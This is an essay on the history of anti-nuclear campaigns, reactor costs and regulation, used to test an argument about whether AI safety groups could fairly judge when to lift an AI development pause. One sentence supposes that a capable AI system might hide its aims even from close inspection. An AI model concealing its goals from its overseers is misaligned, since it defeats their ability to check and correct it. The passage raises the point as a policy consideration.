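# Anti-nuclear groups, the stagnation of nuclear power, and what they suggest about AI safety organizations

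## The argument from nuclear power to AI restriction

Utilities in rich countries ordered dozens of reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s. From the 1970s, environmental and peace organizations campaigned to stop them in courts and licensing hearings, at the ballot box, and at construction sites. New construction then mostly ended, from the late 1970s in the United States and from the late 1980s in much of Europe, and capacity stayed flat or fell for decades. The stagnation of nuclear power refers to this period.

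Critics of AI safety organizations now use this history against them. These organizations work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, and some of them want an AI restriction: a law or treaty that forbids or pauses the development of general AI (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) while allowing narrower systems. According to the critics, anti-nuclear groups kept up their opposition long after the evidence on safety had turned against it, and the guardians of an AI restriction would do the same. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

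1. Campaign groups did much to stop the construction of nuclear power plants.
2. Later evidence showed nuclear power to be safer than the groups had said.
3. The groups went on opposing it.
4. Their funding and identity, and not good reasons, explain why they did.
5. Organizations guarding an AI restriction would be in a similar position.

Therefore such organizations are poor judges of when the restriction should end.

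Someone could accept all of this and still think that general AI is dangerous and that governments should restrict it immediately. But they would have to give up the idea that the organizations that campaigned for the restriction should have much say in when it ends.

The conclusion could also hold if premise 1 is false. Suppose that reactors became too expensive and the protests changed nothing. Groups that went on repeating disproved claims would still have shown how they treat evidence, which is what the conclusion is about. Premise 1 affects how much harm is at stake, because a group with bad judgement may do a great deal of harm if it can delay a technology for forty years, but wastes its donors' money if it has no influence. The influence of past protests is hard to measure. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study that draws lessons from earlier campaigns, puts the influence of protest on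 Germany's nuclear phase-out at 10 to 30 percent.

Premise 4 seems the hardest to establish. A group can reasonably persist in a position after the evidence first given for it has weakened. It might have opposed reactors in 1975 for fear of meltdowns and in 2015 because wind farms cost less, and the newer reason might be a good one. To show that its persistence reflects bias, a critic has to show that the group would have kept its position almost regardless of the evidence. Premise 5 holds only if the AI organizations have similar motives and some real influence over the restriction. Regulators, parliaments and utilities made the decisions about nuclear power, while anti-nuclear groups mostly lobbied, sued and voted. An AI safety organization might do no more than that, or it might advise the agency in charge or supply its staff.

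### Reactors, weapons and licences

A power reactor uses heat from nuclear fuel to boil water, and the steam turns a turbine. Neutrons split uranium nuclei in the fuel, and each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons to keep this chain reaction at a steady rate.

A nuclear bomb uses the same chain reaction as a reactor, but uncontrolled. It needs plutonium, or uranium in which around 90 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. The fuel in most power reactors is only 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so a power reactor cannot explode like a bomb. The danger in a reactor comes from heat, because fuel that has been in use stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape.

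Public debate still linked reactors to bombs, partly out of confusion and partly because the technologies overlap. The plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for weapons, and reactors produce plutonium as they run. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A person could understand that a power station does not explode like a warhead and still oppose it for fear that a government might use the fuel to make weapons.

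A company needs a licence from a government safety regulator to run a reactor. In the United States that regulator has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1975. For most of the American reactors now running, the utility needed a permit to build the plant and then, when it was nearly finished and most of the money had been spent, a licence to operate it. Opponents could contest both at public hearings, so even a small group with a lawyer and a physicist could make its case.

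The public remembers the nuclear industry mainly for three accidents. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments, so the core lost cooling water and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, a power surge during a test blew apart a reactor that had no full containment building, and fallout spread across Europe. At Fukushima in Japan, in March 2011, a tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems, three reactors melted down, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

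### The organizations that opposed reactors

"The anti-nuclear movement" is a loose name for groups that had little in common apart from the cause. The Sierra Club, an American conservation organization founded in 1892, depends on dues and donations, and its members elect the board. It works to protect forests and rivers as well as campaigning on energy. Direct-action groups physically obstruct what they oppose. Police arrested more than 1,400 supporters of the Clamshell Alliance when it occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in 1977. Greenpeace, also a direct-action group, began in 1971 with a voyage towards an American nuclear bomb test in Alaska.

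The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of expert critics founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, published technical studies of reactor safety and sent witnesses to hearings. Peace groups such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament opposed nuclear weapons first and reactors later. Single-issue groups, such as the French network Sortir du nucléaire ("get out of nuclear"), focused on ending nuclear power. Green parties also had to answer to voters. Veterans of the protests against reactors helped found the West German Greens in 1980. The party entered parliament in 1983 and joined the national government in 1998, where it negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the utilities.

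These differences matter for premise 4 because some groups had more to lose than others if nuclear power turned out to be acceptable. The Sierra Club would still have plenty of other work to do, but Sortir du nucléaire would have none.

### What an AI restriction would be

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 shows what an AI restriction might contain. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, defined as any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or take away its power. Work on the most advanced AI would also have to stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system,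 much as a utility needs a licence to run a reactor. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The bill combines two kinds of restriction. The halt on advanced development is a moratorium, meaning that its makers present it as temporary. Its lifting condition, the state of affairs that would end it, is that the new department issues its rules. The ban on superintelligence has no lifting condition, though Congress could repeal it.

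Other proposals differ mainly in how they would end:

- **A fixed term.** In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- **A halt until a regulator is ready.** Development would resume once an agency existed that could test new models for dangerous abilities.
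- **A short halt at the last moment.** The leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, and for no longer than their lead over less careful rivals allowed.
- **A full stop.** Nobody would build general AI until someone could show that it was safe, which might mean never.

The argument from nuclear power is most relevant to the full stop, because some person or body must decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. It has little bearing on a pause that ends on a set date, which requires no such decision.

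Many AI safety organizations ask for none of this. They do technical research, test models or draft standards, and premise 5 does not obviously apply to them. PauseAI and Stop AI, the best-known groups that do want a halt, depart somewhat from the AI safety movement's usual approach. The movement has historically worked mostly behind the scenes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and the activists who now want broad public appeal look to the climate movement as a model.

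The coalition has since widened. A group called Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". The web page for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United, the Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and Public Citizen, a consumer organization that campaigned against reactors in the 1970s. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsers ranging from PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute to the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A teachers' union would carry on much as before if an AI restriction ended, but PauseAI is named after its demand and is much closer to the position of Sortir du nucléaire.

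### The comparison in use

Writers who compare AI with nuclear power rarely spell out all five premises, and they disagree about who was to blame. The computer scientist Aaronson made the argument bluntly in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working at OpenAI. He wrote that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s "felt absolutely sure that they were doing the right thing", but that by tying reactors up in bureaucracy and driving up their cost, they forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and so helped to bring on the climate crisis. These are strong forms of premises 1 and 2. Aaronson does not mention anybody's funding. He uses the example to explain why he won't endorse any detailed forecast about AI, utopian or dystopian, so his lesson applies equally to people who are certain that AI is safe.

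Ng, an AI researcher and educator, says in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, and that the result was millions of early deaths from air pollution. If he is right about the oil companies, the campaign groups seem less responsible for the stagnation of nuclear power. He does raise the question of motive when he turns to AI, writing that he respects people who sincerely fear human extinction, but not organizations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn it against AI. This accusation resembles premise 4, but it concerns how groups choose their arguments, and a group can use opinion polls to pick its slogans and still believe its conclusion.

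A third version places almost none of the blame on the campaigners. In an essay that Gruber (2026) quotes with approval, Jim Prosser writes that the disasters killed nuclear power, and that the industry had no trust to draw on when they happened because it had talked over the public for two decades. On this reading, AI companies are the ones who should study the history.

Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, urges AI campaigners to copy the nuclear freeze movement. The movement grew from a four-page 1980 proposal by the defence analyst Randall Forsberg, who asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. Just over two years later, around a million people marched to Central Park in New York in support. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, scoffs at this choice of model. Whether or not the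 freeze is a good model, it was a campaign against weapons, so its record offers little evidence about whether anti-nuclear groups misjudged nuclear power.

The power station comparison got a more careful treatment in 2023, in a debate among people who mostly took the dangers of AI seriously and disagreed about pausing it. One worry was that AI safety would come to resemble environmentalism, with a large following, few of the most competent researchers, and a habit of obstructing useful work as environmentalists had obstructed nuclear power. Another was that a pause would never end. Opponents of a long pause had in mind legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed expiry date, and they saw three routes to such an outcome:

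- Governments could write an indefinite ban into law from the start, out of the kind of fear that people now feel about human cloning.
- Governments could announce a temporary pause and then extend it. Germany declared a three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima and ended up closing every reactor it had.
- Regulators could make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. In the United States it has remained legal to build a reactor, yet nuclear capacity has hardly moved since 1990.

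The German example is weaker than it looks, because Germany had already legislated a phase-out in 2002. A later government extended the reactors' working lives in 2010. The moratorium of 2011 suspended that extension, so the country was returning to a policy it had left months before. Some moratoria have also ended on or close to schedule. In 1974, biologists stopped certain experiments that spliced genes between organisms, and they resumed them under safety guidelines after a conference the next year.

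None of the three routes requires a biased campaign group. The opponents expect a pause to drag on mainly because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. A capable system might hide its aims even from close inspection, so a rule that demands proof would stay in force by default. Computer chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI could leap ahead when the pause ended, which would give governments another reason to extend it. Blaming AI safety organizations for this danger requires showing that their influence would make a restriction last longer than it otherwise would.

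## Why nuclear construction slowed

American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, then none for about thirty years. They cancelled more than 100 reactors, including all those ordered after 1973. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. The real share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI.

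American nuclear capacity was about 100 gigawatts in 1990 and is about 97 gigawatts now. World capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026), and China has built dozens of reactors since 2000. But electricity use grew faster, so nuclear power's share of world electricity fell from a peak of about 17.5 percent in 1996 to about 9 percent now.

American reactor orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975, two years before the mass arrests at Seabrook and four years before Three Mile Island, so neither event can have started the decline. Lawsuits and licensing challenges began early enough to contribute, as did several problems that had nothing to do with campaigners.

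### Demand, interest and delay

A utility has to predict how much electricity its customers will use when a new plant opens. For decades before the 1973 oil shock, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year. Afterward, growth fell to between 2 and 3 percent. A utility that had 10 gigawatts of capacity and expected new reactors to take ten years would have planned for almost 20 gigawatts at the old growth rate. At 2.5 percent, it would need less than 13, leaving about 70 percent of the planned addition surplus. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which campaigns against reactors cannot explain.

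Borrowing also became more expensive. Utilities paid about 8 percent interest in the early 1970s, and some paid more than 15 percent in 1981. Higher rates hurt reactors more than other power plants, because construction makes up most of the cost of nuclear electricity, and a utility has to borrow for years before the reactor produces any electricity to sell.

Suppose a plant costs $5 billion in materials, equipment and wages. The utility borrows $1 billion at the start of each of five years and opens the plant at the end of the fifth. At 10 percent interest, the first billion has grown to $1.61 billion by opening day, the second to $1.46 billion, and so on down to $1.10 billion for the last, for a total of $6.7 billion. If the finished plant instead stands idle for three years while opponents contest its operating licence, the debt grows by another 10 percent a year, to $8.9 billion. The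 delay adds a third to the cost through interest alone.

| Interest rate | Cost if the plant opens on time | Cost if it opens three years late | Added by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $5.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 10 percent | $6.7 billion | $8.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 15 percent | $7.8 billion | $11.8 billion | $4.0 billion |

Interest rates in those years were high partly to compensate lenders for inflation, so these figures overstate the real burden. The cost of a delay also depends on when it comes. Three years of argument before construction starts cost a utility little, because it has borrowed little. American regulators held the second hearing when a plant was nearly complete, which is about when a delay costs the owner most.

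The first reactor at Seabrook, in New Hampshire, was ready in 1986 but didn't get its full licence until 1990, largely because Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles away, refused to help plan an evacuation. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Campaigners had pressed Massachusetts to refuse, but its governor made the decision, after the Chernobyl accident.

### Why reactors became more expensive to build

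Reactors became more expensive to build, even excluding interest on loans. Economists measure this with the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it overnight and pay no interest.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that overnight costs across 107 American plants more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Builders' costs usually fall with practice, and the industry's own guidelines assume that they will. Since an average across all plants could hide improvement within a single design, the researchers also looked separately at the four standard designs with the most capacity. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

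Detailed accounts exist for one reactor design that did not change between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 percent of the increase in its construction cost. A government cost database last updated in 1988 lists many reasons for the increase, most of which concern regulation. Safety rules had multiplied, engineers kept changing designs to keep up with them, crews had to redo finished work, managers were preoccupied with inspections, and morale was low as a result.

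The researchers then looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff interfering with work on the site. Much of the rest came from a new design with far thicker steel and from slow work. According to interviews from six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because tools and materials were missing or several crews were trying to use the same space.

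The 30 percent figure is weak evidence about the rest of the plant, because the containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The effect of regulation could also be larger than 30 percent, because safety influenced the new design too and some of the slow work may have been an indirect result of the rules. The study does show that bad management would have made these plants expensive even under lighter rules.

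Construction costs rose steeply in the United States but much more gently in many other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all the reactors ever built, and concludes that nothing about nuclear technology makes rising costs inevitable. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus blames the American increase on delays after Three Mile Island, which affected plants amounting to about a third of the American fleet. He also says the country stopped building reactors as a result, although utilities had almost stopped ordering them by 1975, four years before the accident.

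Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest, that the study ignored problems with the French data, and that it included early demonstration reactors. These reactors tend to be expensive for their size, so including them makes later ones look cheaper by comparison. The objection about interest matters most for premise 1. A lawsuit that delays a finished plant adds nothing to its overnight cost, so a study of overnight costs would miss much of the damage campaigners could do.

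Grubler had earlier studied France, where one state-owned utility built a few standard designs quickly, under stable rules and with little interference from opponents. He found that construction costs rose substantially even there, and called this pattern "negative learning". The fuller accounts that the French national audit office published in 2012 show a milder rise. Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite research that found French costs fell when the same firm built the same model repeatedly. The French evidence therefore suggests that reactors tend to get somewhat more expensive even when there is little opposition, but not that they must become as expensive as American ones did.

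### Lawsuits and licensing hearings

The campaigners won their most important legal victory in July 1971. A local coalition in Maryland, worried that the Calvert Cliffs plant would release warm water into Chesapeake Bay, had sued the Atomic Energy Commission for failing to apply a new law that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The commission had planned to consider these effects only when somebody raised them. A federal appeals court ruled that it had to weigh them itself, at every stage, for every plant. The commission rewrote its procedures and issued hardly any licences for about a year and a half.

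The ruling changed licensing for the whole industry, but it did not stop Calvert Cliffs, which opened in 1975 and still runs. That outcome was typical of lawsuits against reactors, which could delay plants and make regulators more cautious but could not close them. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt 1986) notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

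Campaigners also influenced the rules. In 1972 and 1973 the Union of Concerned Scientists and its allies used a long public hearing to question whether emergency cooling systems would work. Some of the government's own engineers shared their doubts, and the Atomic Energy Commission tightened its requirements. The critics had found a real gap in the evidence, so this was not simply obstruction. Other rules had little to do with campaigners. In 1975 a worker using a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire damaged control cables and led to new fire rules, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to many other new rules.

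The best statistical evidence that local opposition raised costs comes from *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), which compares American states. It finds that public opinion, state policy and interest group activity predict the cost and construction time of nuclear plants but not coal plants. If states with strong opposition were simply expensive places to build, their coal plants should have cost more too. The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from organized groups, and the causation may partly run the other way, because delays and cost overruns can turn people against a reactor.

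### Why similar movements had different results

Protest was widespread in several countries that built reactors at very different speeds. Kitschelt argues that the speeds differed because political institutions determined how much each movement could achieve. He compared four democracies by how easily opponents could take part in decisions, through parties, courts and hearings, and by how well the government could carry out a policy once it had chosen one. The delays in the table are averages for plants that utilities had expected to finish between 1976 and 1980.

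| Country | Access for opponents | Government's ability to carry out its policy | Average delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Easy | Weak | 86 months |
| West Germany | Difficult | Weak | 56 months |
| Sweden | Easy | Strong | 26 months |
| France | Difficult | Strong | 16 months |

At 10 percent interest, an 86-month delay nearly doubles what a utility had already spent when the delay began, while a 16-month delay adds about 14 percent. A government's ability to carry out its policy seems to matter more than whether opponents have access to the debate. Sweden gave opponents of nuclear power that access and held a referendum in 1980 that led parliament to promise a phase-out by 2010. It still finished all twelve planned reactors and later dropped the promise.

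A rival explanation is that countries without oil companies of their own had to protect their nuclear programmes. Kitschelt answers that West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, and neither managed to copy France. His own evidence is limited because it covers only four countries, and because the American delays include plants that utilities deliberately slowed when they no longer needed the electricity.

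Other studies mostly support the emphasis on institutions. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (2024) finds that opponents brought a considerable number of lawsuits in France, as they did in the United States and West Germany, but the French courts did little to slow the programme. By contrast, Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German opponents used the courts and the powers of the federal states, and how Swiss opponents used direct democracy. *Government Credible Commitment to the Nuclear Power Industry* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) considers the problem from the investor's side. A company that needs ten years to finish a plant wants assurance that the government will not change its policy during construction, which some governments are poorly placed to give.

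Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, widened the comparison to 18 rich countries before Chernobyl and measured how far each fell short of its planned nuclear capacity. He found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, splits among political leaders, and how much the movement was asking for. Keeping a country from starting a nuclear programme is easier than making it abandon one, and the movements in Denmark, Ireland and Norway only had to prevent a start. Austria, by contrast, had already finished its first reactor, at Zwentendorf, when voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and the plant never opened.

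Kolb also notes that some scholars doubt whether the movements caused the cutbacks at all. Earlier studies had found only weak and contradictory evidence that stronger movements achieved more. This counts against premise 1, because if the groups were the main cause, countries with stronger groups should have built fewer nuclear plants.

### Politics after Chernobyl

Coal and oil interests also opposed nuclear power. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) argue that these interests took advantage of the fear that followed Chernobyl. In data on 34 countries, the growth in operating reactors fell after 1986 by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in the average democracy and by at most 0.3 in the other countries. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, traces the decline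 to longer construction delays in democracies and finds a sharper slowdown in countries with large fossil fuel reserves.

Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil-fuel companies with votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, the same politician was more likely to vote against nuclear power when they had received more of this money. The effect was concentrated in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, even compared with other Labour members. They did not speak more about other safety issues, which suggests that they were defending coal.

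This gives some support to Ng's claim that fossil-fuel companies helped turn the public against nuclear power, though not to his claim about how much harm they did. But it fits the American timeline badly. The paper counts operating reactors, and a reactor that opened in 1986 had been planned since around 1973. More than a dozen American reactors started up between mid-1986 and 1990, and utilities had ordered all of them before orders collapsed. After 1990 there were almost none left to finish, so the number of American reactors would have stopped growing at about that time even without Chernobyl.

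The researchers name environmental groups as the other main source of opposition in the United States but do not measure the groups' influence. Money from coal companies and lawsuits from conservationists may well have reinforced each other. If so, dividing the blame between them is partly arbitrary.

### Germany's phase-out

Anti-nuclear campaigners have their best claim to success in Germany. Local opposition to a planned plant at Wyhl, where protesters occupied the site in 1975, grew into a national movement and then into a political party. Germany started building no new reactors after 1982. A 2002 law committed the country to phasing out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government interrupted the phase-out in 2010 by extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

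Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline, while large crowds demonstrated against nuclear power. Later that month, her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for nearly six decades, to a Green-led coalition. An ethics commission recommended a phase-out, and parliament approved one that summer by a huge majority. The thesis *Atomkraft Nein Danke* notes that the new law had no revision clause, and that Britain, France and the United States did little more than review safety after the same accident. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

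*Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the probability of a nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. If Germany had a 50 percent chance of leaving nuclear power without any protests, this would imply a 60 to 80 percent chance with them. The estimate does not mean that protest was responsible for 10 to 30 percent of the closures.

Harrison estimated the range by judgement, without a statistical model, after a few hours of reading on each of several campaigns, so it is best read as an informed guess. An early version of the measure exaggerated the protests' influence by treating the phase-out as certain once they had happened. Harrison revised the definition after a reader objected.

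It may also be too low if protest includes the movement of the 1970s as well as the demonstrations of 2011. The demonstrations might have changed little by themselves, but without the earlier movement there might have been no Green party, no law of 2002 to go back to, and no rival that could take Merkel's voters. The movement as a whole is probably why Germany responded to Fukushima differently from Britain.

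Italy also decided by referendum. It voted in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and closed its four plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011, three months after Fukushima. In both countries, the accidents gave campaigners an opportunity they were prepared to use.

### The regulatory ratchet

Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) instead attributes the slowdown in the United States to increasingly strict rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Rule changes during construction did the most harm. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. Anti-nuclear groups could block individual plants, but they never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after Three Mile Island.

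Heninger calls this a regulatory ratchet, because the rules tightened and did not loosen again. A regulator might behave this way because people blame it for accidents but don't thank it for cheap electricity, so the rules could have tightened even without campaigners. Heninger says he does not know whether the commission simply had bad incentives or activists used it on purpose to slow nuclear power down, and Premise 1 depends heavily on the answer.

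Some people in the energy industry think regulation is one of several obstacles to nuclear construction, and perhaps not the largest. Electricity markets, for example, poorly reward a plant that is expensive to build and then runs for sixty years. They consider "over-regulation killed nuclear" a poor summary that people who talk about AI policy repeat without checking. They also doubt that the story applies to AI, since an industry that loses its welders and suppliers is harder to restart than one that writes software.

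Others answer that regulation may have done much to make nuclear power uncompetitive in the 1970s and 1980s, even if it is not the main obstacle today. This historical claim seems right. The accounts from 1976 to 1987 describe many cases of crews redoing work because the rules had changed. But tightening regulation cannot explain why utilities also cancelled coal plants, or why skilled workers spent so much of the day waiting for tools.

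Heninger's other evidence is that South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. This shows that the American cost was avoidable, but not that regulation caused it, because South Korea also kept the same companies building similar reactors one after another. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently checked cost figures from South Korea, Japan and China are scarce.

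### Recent reactors and the change of policy

Newer projects provide a rough test of how much campaigners slowed construction, because campaigners had much less to do with them. Congress and the commission had replaced the two American licences with a single one, which the owner gets before construction starts, removing the late hearing that had been so costly at Seabrook. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia used this system and had federal loan guarantees, but they still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost around $35 billion against an original estimate of $14 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina had placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed.

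European projects also ran late and over budget. Construction of Flamanville 3 in France began in 2007, and the reactor was supposed to open in 2012 at a cost of €3.3 billion. It joined the grid in December 2024, after years of trouble with faulty welds, at roughly four times the planned construction cost. At Hinkley Point C in England, the French utility EDF first expected to spend £18 billion in 2015 prices. By 2024 its estimate had risen to between £31 billion and £35 billion in the same prices, and it expected the first reactor to open between 2029 and 2031. EDF blamed part of this on about 7,000 design changes it had made to satisfy British rules.

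Anti-nuclear groups may be partly responsible for these overruns as well, because they helped stop construction for a generation and the industry lost its skilled workers as a result. But they are to blame for that loss only to the extent that they caused the stoppage. The loss of workers also does not explain why costs rose in the 1970s, when the industry was building more reactors than ever.

Some governments have meanwhile turned back toward nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump issued four executive orders on it. They called for 300 gigawatts of new plants by 2050, about three times current US capacity, and for faster testing and licensing, according to SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*. One order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026), a paper by the consultancy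 Alvarez & Marsal, reports that federal support included $17.5 billion in financing by August 2026 and attributes the revival partly to demand from data centres. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government has drafted a law to bring nuclear power back. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025.

Some people who don't object to nuclear power dislike how the American change came about. A few weeks after the orders, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member and former chair of the commission, without giving a cause. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering worries that doubts about the regulator's independence could revive an anti-nuclear movement that had faded as concern about climate change grew. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that the government is undermining nuclear regulation to supply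 AI companies with power.

The new policy will be a better test of the ratchet than anything in the past, because it loosens the rules while demand is growing. Results will take a while, since no large reactor started after the orders could be running yet.

### How much of the stagnation to put down to the groups

The causes multiplied one another's effects, so nobody can divide the stagnation neatly among them. In the worked example, three years of delay cost $0.9 billion at 5 percent interest and $4 billion at 15 percent. A group that caused the delay did not control the interest rate, so whether to attribute the smaller or the larger sum to it is a matter of choice.

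In the United States, anti-nuclear groups may account for roughly 8 to 25 percent of the decline in nuclear construction. This estimate is the product of two guesses. The first is that stricter rules and the delays they caused explain between a third and a half of the decline, with weak demand, expensive borrowing and bad management explaining the rest. The second is that campaigners caused between a quarter and a half of those rules and delays, with accidents, engineers and the regulator's own caution causing the rest. The groups' share could exceed one half only if regulation explained nearly all of the decline and campaigners caused most of that regulation, which is hard to believe given the collapse in orders in 1974 and 1975.

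Activists' share of the responsibility was probably larger in Germany, where the movement as a whole may deserve half the credit or more for the phase-out, and in Austria, where a referendum kept a finished plant from opening. In France their share was close to zero until the 1990s. Premise 1 is about right for parts of Europe but too strong for the United States, which cancelled more reactors than any other country. Aaronson's version blames activists for much more than the American record supports.

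## How the evidence on nuclear safety changed

Premise 2 is that later evidence showed nuclear power to be safer than the groups had said. Dates matter because someone who doubted a safety system in 1972, before anybody had tried it in a working reactor, had better grounds than someone who repeated the doubt in 1990. The critics had a good case in the first big technical dispute, which was over emergency cooling.

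### The core-cooling hearings

Regulators at first relied on the containment building to hold the radioactive material in, even if the fuel melted. Then utilities ordered larger reactors, whose fuel gives off more heat after shutdown, and in 1967 a task force of the Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that a molten core might break through the containment. From then on, safety depended on the emergency cooling system, whose tanks and pumps flood the core with water after a pipe breaks. The commission had planned a test reactor to study such accidents since the early 1960s, but it kept diverting money to a new type of reactor, according to an official history from its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

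In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated mock core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that engineers could not reliably predict what would happen. They did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in shape as well as size. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

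After the news got out, the agency held a public hearing in 1972 and 1973 that took 135 days over a year and a half. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) describes how sixty citizens' groups took part as a coalition, with the Union of Concerned Scientists supplying the technical expertise. The other participants were the agency's own staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of utilities. The final rule changed the requirements only slightly, although the NRC history calls the changes important.

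The test reactor finally ran its first nuclear-powered test in December 1978. Operators opened valves to imitate a broken pipe, and the metal cladding around the fuel peaked at 516°C, far below the licensing limit of about 1,200°C. Time reported that Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the test meaningless because the reactor had less than 2 percent of a typical plant's output. His colleague Robert Pollard compared it to "using a kite to prove a moon rocket will work".

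That was a fair objection in 1978, since the industry had itself dismissed the 1971 results as coming from an unrealistic model. In May 1979, the cladding reached 641°C in a second test at higher power. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) found that in both tests, water surging through the core cooled the cladding within about eight seconds, before the emergency pumps had started. The computer models had not predicted this cooling. The critics had been right that the models were unreliable, but the models had overstated the danger.

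In later tests, experimenters deliberately suppressed the early surge and disabled parts of the emergency system. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) reports that the cladding still stayed well below the limit and that only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core. In the late 1980s German engineers ran tests with a full-size reactor vessel and found that emergency water reached the bottom more easily than small models had suggested, which largely answered the objection about scale. The doubt about emergency cooling after a large pipe break was therefore reasonable in 1972, weaker after 1979 and hard to defend by 1990.

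### What the accidents taught

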